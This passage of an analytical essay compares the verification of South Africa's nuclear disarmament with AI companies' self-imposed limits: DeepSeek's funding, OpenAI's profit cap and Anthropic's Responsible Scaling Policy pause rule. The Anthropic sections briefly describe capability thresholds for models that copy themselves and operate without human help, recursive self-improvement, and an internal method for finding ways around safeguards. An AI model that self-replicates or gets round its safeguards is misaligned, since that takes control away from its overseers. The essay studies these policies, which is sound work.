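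The team then made two calculations. In one, it estimated the most the pilot plant could have produced. The inspectors used thousands of daily records to work out when each part of the plant was running and how well, doing much of the arithmetic on hand calculators. If the plant could have made much more than South Africa had declared, South Africa might have hidden some of the product.

The other calculation followed uranium-235, the kind of uranium that enrichment concentrates. All of the uranium-235 that enters a plant must end up in the product, the waste or the equipment. For example, if a plant takes in 100 tonnes of uranium containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235, and 300 kilograms end up in the product, the remaining 400 should be in the waste, at a concentration of about 0.4%. If the operators wrongly record the concentration as 0.37%, about 30 kilograms will seem to be missing.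 That is more than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

In 1992 the team reported "apparent discrepancies" of this kind at both enrichment plants. The South Africans had measured the valuable product carefully but not the waste, which they considered nearly worthless. This could innocently explain the discrepancies, but the inspectors still had to test that explanation.

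For the pilot plant, the inspectors rechecked the records and found that those from the clean-out after it closed explained much of the gap. By September 1993 they judged it reasonable to conclude that the plant's output matched both its intake and the declared amount, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The larger plant took longer, and *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes how the inspectors modelled its operation day by day. For one period, the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the waste than the accounts did. Samples of the stored waste confirmed the operating records and showed that the accountants had used inaccurate standard values.

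Some uranium was in thousands of waste drums. Inspectors made rough estimates at first, and measuring the drums properly took many years. The agency did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. By then South Africa had accepted a further agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

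### Sites, staff and the hidden programme

South African officials let the inspectors go wherever they asked, and eventually confirmed in a letter that they could do so at any time. In 1992, the inspectors asked to visit the Kalahari test site, based on information from other governments. Officials told them that a building there was an air force store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and accurately reported no evidence of nuclear testing, since South Africa had never carried out a test there. But they did not discover the site's two shafts for nuclear tests.

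The agency's 1992 report also did not mention a weapons programme, although the inspectors knew that the uranium might have come from one. South Africa had no obligation to say what the uranium had been for, and the inspectors confirmed the amount without learning its history. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, later recalled, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie." Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, said afterwards that the agency would have had to raise the matter, because the country had far more of this uranium than its research reactor could explain.

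De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, and South Africa arranged interviews with people who had worked on the bombs. The inspectors compared the amounts of enriched uranium sent to and returned from the weapons factory, and found that all of it had come back. They also spent several days in a vault matching serial numbers on the remaining parts to the logbooks for each bomb.

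Some of the evidence was already gone, because on 17 March, a week before his speech, de Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents, and his officials had finished most of it by 23 March. South Africa had kept no records of dismantling its first device or of the unenriched uranium it had used in experiments. It also refused to name the foreign suppliers of some imported uranium or show the shipping papers. The agency could say only that it had found no sign of anything missing.

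The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if repairing it would be slower or more expensive than making a new one. They applied the same standard to the two test shafts. In July 1993, with inspectors watching, workers filled the shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete, so that reopening them would cost more than digging new ones. The agency let South Africa keep ordinary machine tools for commercial work, and inspectors later checked what they were being used for. The remaining weapons documents were burned in the desert after the inspectors had finished with them.

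South Africa kept the enriched uranium, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) puts at several hundred kilograms, and uses it for research and to produce medical isotopes. A future government that left the treaty would therefore already have the material that took the old programme more than a decade to make, although inspectors would probably notice if it disappeared. South Africa gave the agency its production figures but would not publish the total, saying this would be unwise because the uranium was all in one place. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the secrecy made little sense when everyone already knew the store held at least six bombs' worth.

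### How much inspection explains

De Klerk decided to dismantle South Africa's bombs two years before the first inspectors arrived. His government no longer faced the enemies that the bombs were meant to deter, and it was preparing to give up power. Inspections therefore did not cause the disarmament, but they could give other governments grounds to believe that all the uranium was accounted for.

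South Africa joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but violated it during the 1980s through Project Coast, its biological and chemical weapons programme. De Klerk's government closed Project Coast in the early 1990s, when the country was in the same strategic position as when it gave up its nuclear weapons. International inspectors checked the end of the nuclear programme but not the closure of Project Coast. In 1994 the United States and Britain were still pressing South Africa for assurances about Project Coast, and in 1997 police found trunks of its documents that officials had supposedly destroyed.

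North Korea admitted inspectors but still regarded the United States and South Korea as enemies. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from North Korea's nuclear plants did not match the government's declaration. The government refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had caught the discrepancy within months, but they could not make North Korea disarm, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

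The Soviet Union was also facing a powerful rival, and its leaders would probably have rejected a biological weapons treaty that required thorough inspections. Blaming the failure only on the missing inspections is therefore misleading, since a government's willingness to accept inspectors depends partly on what it intends to do. But biological programmes can be inspected. In 1995 UN inspectors got the Iraqi government to admit that it had made biological weapons, partly by showing that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. The Security Council had forced Iraq to accept these inspections after it lost a war, and nobody could have forced the Soviet Union to do the same.

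The United States did not restart its offensive programme when it learned how much the Soviet Union had built. The Soviet violation gave it little reason to, because it had never thought it needed the weapons, Nixon had not made his decision conditional on Soviet restraint, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

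## DeepSeek's refusal of outside money, 2023 to 2026

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took no money from outside investors between its founding in 2023 and June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also started. Like Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons, DeepSeek's refusal of outside money did not depend on what any rival did. But Nixon announced his decision publicly, while Liang never promised that DeepSeek would keep refusing investors. Between June and October 2026 it raised more than 155 billion yuan (about $23 billion), including 20 billion yuan of Liang's own money.

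### A hedge fund pays for a laboratory

High-Flyer trades by algorithm, and it was buying AI chips long before it set up DeepSeek. According to 于's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a magazine interview with Liang, High-Flyer's first supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 chips. The second, a 2021 project, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Many in the industry thought 10,000 was the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and at most five companies in China had more.

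When the interviewer asked in May 2023 who would pay for the research, Liang said that High-Flyer had an adequate budget and could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He had also approached venture capital firms, but they wanted quick products and a way to sell their stakes, so he expected little from them while DeepSeek put research first. At this stage, DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money partly by choice and partly because investors would probably not have accepted Liang's terms.

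The same journalist raised the subject again in July 2024, in an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. Liang answered that DeepSeek had no financing plans "in the short term". He said its problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money. He also argued that if more investment always brought more innovation, the big companies would already have monopolised innovation.

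None of this was a promise to keep refusing outside money. Liang did make a promise in the interview about publishing DeepSeek's models. Asked whether the company would stop doing so, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done, he replied, "We will not change to closed source." He spoke about investors only for the short term. Lazarus (2026) writes in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that Liang had "spent years refusing outside money", but he could end this practice without breaking his word.

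DeepSeek's refusal of outside money comes closest to restraint in the strict sense after early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models had made it famous and it could have chosen its investors. When it opened talks in April 2026, its reported valuation rose from $10 billion to at least $45 billion in about three weeks. Investors that eager would probably have paid a good price a year earlier.

### What it achieved with High-Flyer's money

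Liang had his researchers look for ways to get more out of each chip. In 2024 he estimated that the best Chinese models needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker design and training methods, and the other to learning less from the same data.

DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, narrowed the gap. Its new version of attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another, needed only 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), about a seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price.

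R1 matched much more expensive Western systems and briefly shook American technology stocks, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which, like R1, anyone could download.

DeepSeek substituted better algorithms for the chips it lacked. Liang wanted to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, and was not trying to slow AI down. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety.

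### What more money could have bought

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so DeepSeek could not simply have ordered what American companies ordered. But the chips were still on sale in China. 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the American technology publication The Information, puts the 2026 price there of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at about 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. A billion yuan buys about 420 chips at that price, compared with about 2,100 at a fifth of it. Export controls greatly reduced the number of chips a given sum could buy, but more money would still have bought more of them.

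Outsiders could not tell how many chips DeepSeek had. It publicly acknowledged 10,000 A100s, but ChinaTalk quotes a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's later Hopper chips, counting those in High-Flyer's clusters. If Patel was right, refusing investors had limited DeepSeek's computing power much less than outsiders would have concluded from the public figure.

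DeepSeek could also have spent outside money on data. Before the first funding round closed, Liang answered investors' questions online for four hours. An unofficial transcript later circulated in China, and Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates part of it. Liang has not confirmed the text, so it is weaker evidence than his interviews.

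In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek lacked the capital to pay for as much high-quality data labelling as American companies did. Half of its core researchers were doing the labelling themselves, writing or marking examples from which a model learns. But he later told another questioner that DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand its labelling as fast as possible, and that the bottleneck was time. The two answers could both be true if money had been the main constraint earlier. Liang said that OpenAI and Anthropic had started sooner, with more capital and more chips, while Chinese companies had been working on it seriously for only half a year. With outside money, DeepSeek could perhaps have started sooner too.

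More money would have made less difference to exploratory research. Liang said his researchers' work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after training, needed ideas but very few chips.

### Why Liang changed course

The first reports of talks, in April 2026, were about raising at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time*. By 6 May, the reported target had risen to up to $7.35 billion.

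DeepSeek's costs had outgrown its original source of money, High-Flyer. In the first seven months of 2026 it spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, according to a Chinese business report, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. That was eleven times the cost of High-Flyer's 2021 supercomputer and more than a tenth of all the money High-Flyer managed that year, most of which would have belonged to clients. The Information put DeepSeek's revenue for the same seven months at about 475 million yuan.

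DeepSeek was also losing some of its researchers to ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026). By September DeepSeek had about 300 employees and planned to recruit 150 more. The report lists the main uses of the new money as hiring and keeping staff, computing infrastructure, and model development. A funding round can help a company hire and keep staff even before it spends the money, because the round puts a price on any shares that employees hold.

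There were also reports that Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled that April, had prompted the fundraising. The evidence for this is thin, although the timing fits. In the published part of the transcript, Liang discusses Anthropic and OpenAI's lead in labelled data but does not mention Mythos. DeepSeek's rising costs and loss of researchers are enough to explain why it needed money, though Mythos may have made the need feel more urgent.

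### Money without votes

DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and the company was worth just over 350 billion yuan afterwards, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). These figures are better supported than most reports about DeepSeek because a Chinese luggage maker that had invested indirectly had to disclose them to regulators in July. They imply that investors in the round got about 14% of the company.

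Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that Liang put the most into the round, about 20 billion yuan "out of his own pocket". The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Earlier reports had said that a state fund for the chip industry would lead the round.

Outside investors put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang rather than buying shares in DeepSeek itself, so they would share in the gains but had no votes in the company. They also had to keep their stakes for five years, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). In return, they got access to confidential financial information and preferential rights to join later rounds.

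Unlike the other investors, China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was free to sell at any time, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. It invested 1 billion yuan, which bought a stake of about 0.3% at the valuation in the filing. That stake is too small to outvote Liang, although a government has other ways to influence a company.

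Before the money arrived, Liang had raised his personal stake from 1% to 34% and held all the votes, according to company registration records reported by 钛媒体. When the interviewer asked about funding in 2023 and 2024, he did not name control as a reason. The terms of the June round suggest that control mattered a great deal to him, since he spent 20 billion yuan and gave nearly all the other investors no say.

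### The second round

Talks on a second round began within weeks. In July DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. It then told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, as Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. People familiar with the matter said one reason was Liang's frustration that his remarks to the first investors had spread online. The suspension was therefore not a return to refusing capital. By early August DeepSeek had resumed the round and was seeking 50 billion yuan, according to Zhang (2026) in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*.

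The round closed in October at nearly $16 billion. The best source is *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* by The Information, which obtained details of who invested. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the round was complete, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
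|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | Just over 350 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Share of the company sold | About 14% | About 17% |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From state-owned investors | 2% of the money | 27% of the money |

DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, and 凤凰网 gives two reasons. Over the round's four months, the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended badly, after shares in its listed Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen sharply. DeepSeek would have needed only about 27% more money to buy the same number of servers at the higher price, so the reserve, or simply strong investor demand,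 probably explains more of the doubling.

At the higher price, the whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 chips. That is an upper bound, because DeepSeek also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff.

State-owned investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, contributed roughly 28 billion yuan of the second round. According to the transcript of his meeting with the first investors, Liang had said that the government would not give him "a single cent". The state-owned investors' money was not a gift, so it did not strictly contradict him, but it gave DeepSeek large state-owned shareholders after three years without them.

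凤凰网 describes the partnership, the lack of voting rights and the lock-up as terms of the June round only. It is unclear whether the October investors accepted the same terms, but Liang would have kept control either way. Even if all of them had received votes in proportion to their money, they would have held about 17% of the votes, leaving him with more than 80%.

The lock-up ends before its five years are up if DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange. The company has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology market, according to 金融界. Public shareholders could then sell whenever they disliked Liang's priorities, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for him to raise money again.

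### What Liang still refuses to do

Liang told investors in 2026 that he would continue to forgo some ways of making money. A source told Jiang and Chen that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. Fan and Li report that Liang also promised at least one group of investors to keep developing open-source models. In the transcript, he says that specialised products for finance or medicine should wait and that AI companies should earn a reasonable profit. His pricing rule in 2024 was much the same, ruling out both subsidies and exorbitant profits.

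But his position on products had shifted. In 2023 he said that DeepSeek did only research and left applications to others. In 2024 he said that nothing stopped DeepSeek from building applications if it needed to, although the interviewer praised it as the only one of China's seven large-model startups to have given up the "want it all" approach of combining research with consumer products. By 2026 he wanted a general-purpose agent, software that carries out tasks for its user, starting with one that writes code. He answered "we want it all" when an investor asked how he would balance research with the demands of the capital markets.

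A coding agent also serves Liang's research. He said he wanted each new model to help DeepSeek build a more capable successor faster, which is a form of recursive self-improvement. After investors arrived, Liang held to his focus on AGI more than to his refusal to make products. His way of pursuing AGI gives rivals no reason to slow down.

Liang can keep control through his votes, but his other assurances depend on his own wishes. The partnership prevents investors from forcing him to chase quick revenue or close his models, but he could still choose to do either.

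### Rivals did not count on it

Other Chinese AI companies went on raising money while DeepSeek refused it. In January 2026 Moonshot AI raised $700 million and StepFun reportedly raised $717 million, according to Lazarus. There is no sign that either would have raised more if it had expected DeepSeek to raise money too. DeepSeek's shortage of money may even have made it easier for ByteDance and Xiaomi to hire its researchers.

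Rivals responded to DeepSeek's V2 prices. ByteDance cut the price of its best model to match, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs too. In Gelman and Salop's model, a small entrant avoids this kind of response by limiting how much it can sell. DeepSeek had few chips of its own, but it published its models, so other companies could run them for customers it could not serve. Its limited capacity therefore gave larger competitors little protection.

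A rival that had planned on DeepSeek staying short of money would have had little time to adjust, because the 50-billion-yuan round closed about two months after the first reports of talks. Turning the money into computing power takes longer, especially where export controls make chips scarce.

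## OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's pledge to pause

DeepSeek's first outside investors agreed to have no votes. OpenAI had earlier asked its investors to accept a cap on their profits, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training new models if its safety measures fell behind. Unlike DeepSeek, both companies published their limits as rules. OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025, and Anthropic removed its pause rule in February 2026.

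### A ceiling on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

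Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $600 million, the cap would make no difference. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap let OpenAI raise far more than it could have raised in donations, but it put off investors who were counting on a small chance of an enormous gain. Suppose an investor sees a 2% chance that a stake will be worth 500 times its price, and otherwise expects to lose everything. Ordinary shares would return 10 times the investment on average, but shares capped at 100 times would return only twice. An investor who wanted an average return of at least three times to justify the risk would buy the ordinary shares and refuse the capped ones.

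OpenAI grew large despite the cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months after OpenAI introduced the cap, and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. By then, OpenAI had also reportedly arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

### Investors make removal a condition

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December OpenAI said investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In March 2025 it agreed a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

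OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gave a different reason in May 2025, saying that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make extreme profits less likely. But if extreme profits had become unlikely, the cap would have cost investors little, giving them less reason to want it removed.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

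The nonprofit's gain or loss from this exchange depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims of investors and staff had totaled $1 trillion, and leave aside the extra shares. If OpenAI ended up worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap and would get $312 billion from its 26% stake. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the cap and would get $1.3 trillion from its stake. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. The exchange therefore leaves the nonprofit better off in moderate outcomes but worse off in the extreme ones, which were the reason for having a cap.

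In Schelling's house sale, the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a similar position to the third party. It stood to collect any profits above the investors' cap, and it gave up that claim in return for shares. But it was hardly independent, because its board also controlled the company that wanted the cap removed.

### The promise to assist a rival

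In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This would be a far larger sacrifice than the profit cap, since OpenAI would have to stop competing just as a rival was about to win. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival was close enough, careful enough and sufficiently aligned with its values. The promise requires no sacrifice until then, and the charter sets no penalty for ignoring it and no procedure for changing it.

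OpenAI kept the charter, including this clause, through the 2025 restructuring. There is no public sign that it has ever applied it. Applying the clause has become harder, because OpenAI would have to tell shareholders who have invested tens of billions of dollars that it was going to help a competitor.

### Anthropic's rule for pausing

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse.

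Anthropic promised to pause scaling or postpone releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with a level's safety requirements. It defined scaling as making models more capable, through either more computing power or better algorithms. It therefore could not comply by switching from more computing power to better algorithms, as it could under a limit on chips alone.

Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would barely pass one test and have almost four times as much effective compute by the next. It would then still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous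 level.

If a test gave a warning before the security required for the next level was ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, it would write a better test, revise the policy and continue. If the warning was justified, training would not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

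Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. This mattered because a company that needs revenue from each new model to pay for its chips may be unable to stop. But the policy did not require a cash reserve of any particular size or give outsiders another way to check that the company was prepared.

The 2023 policy made little allowance for competition. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

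### Changes before the rule was tested

Anthropic loosened the policy several times before removing the pause rule. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) says it had completed one set of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

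The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also added a footnote about rivals, which remained in version 2.2 in May 2025. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge that total risk and press the American government to regulate.

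In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security required at level 3, which no longer had to protect models from staff with access to the systems that handled the weights. Anthropic argued that theft by these few people would not much affect the risks that level 3 addressed. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

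There is no public record of the rule stopping a training run. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed level 3 protections, but it had them ready and released the model. The rule may therefore have worked by making staff finish the safeguards on time. It is harder to tell how strictly Anthropic judged whether a model had crossed a threshold.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgment than it wanted. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because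 doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

### What replaced the pause rule

Two weeks after the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to keep its level 3 protections. It recommended that the industry adopt security strong enough to keep governments from stealing a model, but said it could not commit to doing so alone.

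Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months instead of promising to stop at a threshold. Each report must assess the risks of the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk.

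Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of what it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one of them, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. The October version of the roadmap also includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets such goals, but missing one does not oblige it to stop training. Version 3.0 does not include Anthropic's earlier promise to keep its finances ready for a pause.

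### What Anthropic still promises

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only once Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to develop one. In February 2026, "highly capable" meant that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic has since revised the definition. Under the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), a model qualifies if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or is about to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means growth of about 81-fold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement.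 Under the old rule, Anthropic could have had to stop training much earlier, for example over a model that helped people with a basic scientific background make biological weapons.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
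| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards at least match theirs overall, as far as it can tell |
| At least one competitor has or will soon have such a model but cannot make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

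A careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from its promise by catching up. Suppose Anthropic's rivals are six months behind, and Anthropic considers a two-month lead too small to be significant. If it stops while they continue at the same speed, the promise delays it by about four months. After that, Anthropic is free to resume even without a strong argument that its model is safe.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is conditional, and the condition is hard to meet. Anthropic needs strong evidence about all the relevant companies, including what they are developing in private. It acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its own judgment. If a company wanted Anthropic to hold back, that company and every other one near the threshold would have to make their safety work visible.

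Anthropic did not change these promises between February and July 2026. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Under the current text, it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the decision with the company. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

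### Would a lone pause have helped?

Anthropic defended dropping the rule by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

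The argument is strongest for a company level with its rivals or slightly behind, whose pause would hardly slow the most advanced work. A company in the lead can stop for a while without putting a careless rival in front, which is why, under the appendix, Anthropic is still supposed to delay in that case. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. Nobody knows whether it would have, because Anthropic is not known to have paused while the rule was in force.

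Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it said their models would not excuse its own. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said it had expected conditions to be more favourable to regulation and cooperation by 2026. This resembles the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because the rule was attractive to announce while it might persuade others to follow, but unattractive to carry out once they had not.

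*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects objections from people who had taken the rule as a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others pointed out that Anthropic's staff had used the rule to answer critics and recruit people worried about safety. The critics argue that if a company can drop a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, the promise was never a commitment, because that is when others need to rely on it.

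Anthropic's defenders reply that every version of the policy said the company could revise it. But Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the rule merely because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund also preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

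The rule was not a credible commitment, as critics rightly say, because Anthropic could remove it before having to obey it. But it did give staff a deadline for building the level 3 protections, and 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. It affected safeguards, but there is no evidence that it made Anthropic buy fewer chips or train a model more slowly.

### Who could change the rules

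OpenAI could not remove its profit cap on its own. Microsoft and other investors had to exchange their old rights for shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could also have gone to court to block the restructuring. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. Outside supervision therefore helped preserve the nonprofit's control, although it did not save the cap.

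Anthropic needed only its board's approval to make the change, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, but the trust could not veto the change.

| | OpenAI's profit cap | Anthropic's pause rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | The nonprofit's board and major investors, with two attorneys general able to object | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
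| Time needed | About 13 months from the first reports of the plan | About 13 months from early staff discussions |
| What the company gave up | 26% of the shares to the nonprofit, and the plan to end its control | No payment or shares, but some people's trust |

Anthropic took as long as OpenAI to make its change, but it was not waiting for anyone outside the company. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. thezvi reports that the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before its publication. People who had joined Anthropic or defended it because of the pause rule had no say in the decision and no claim to compensation.

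The board can change the promises about competitors in the same way. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Some of the amendments made it stricter. For example, the trust can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But the trust still has only a consultative role when Anthropic changes the policy itself.

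## AI companies that bought less computing power than they could

OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's pause rule were published promises. Microsoft, Anthropic and Apple have also bought less computing power than they could afford, but for business reasons and without promising to continue. Competitors could see some of these decisions in leases, contracts and quarterly accounts, though the reasons were harder to see.

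### The data centres Microsoft dropped

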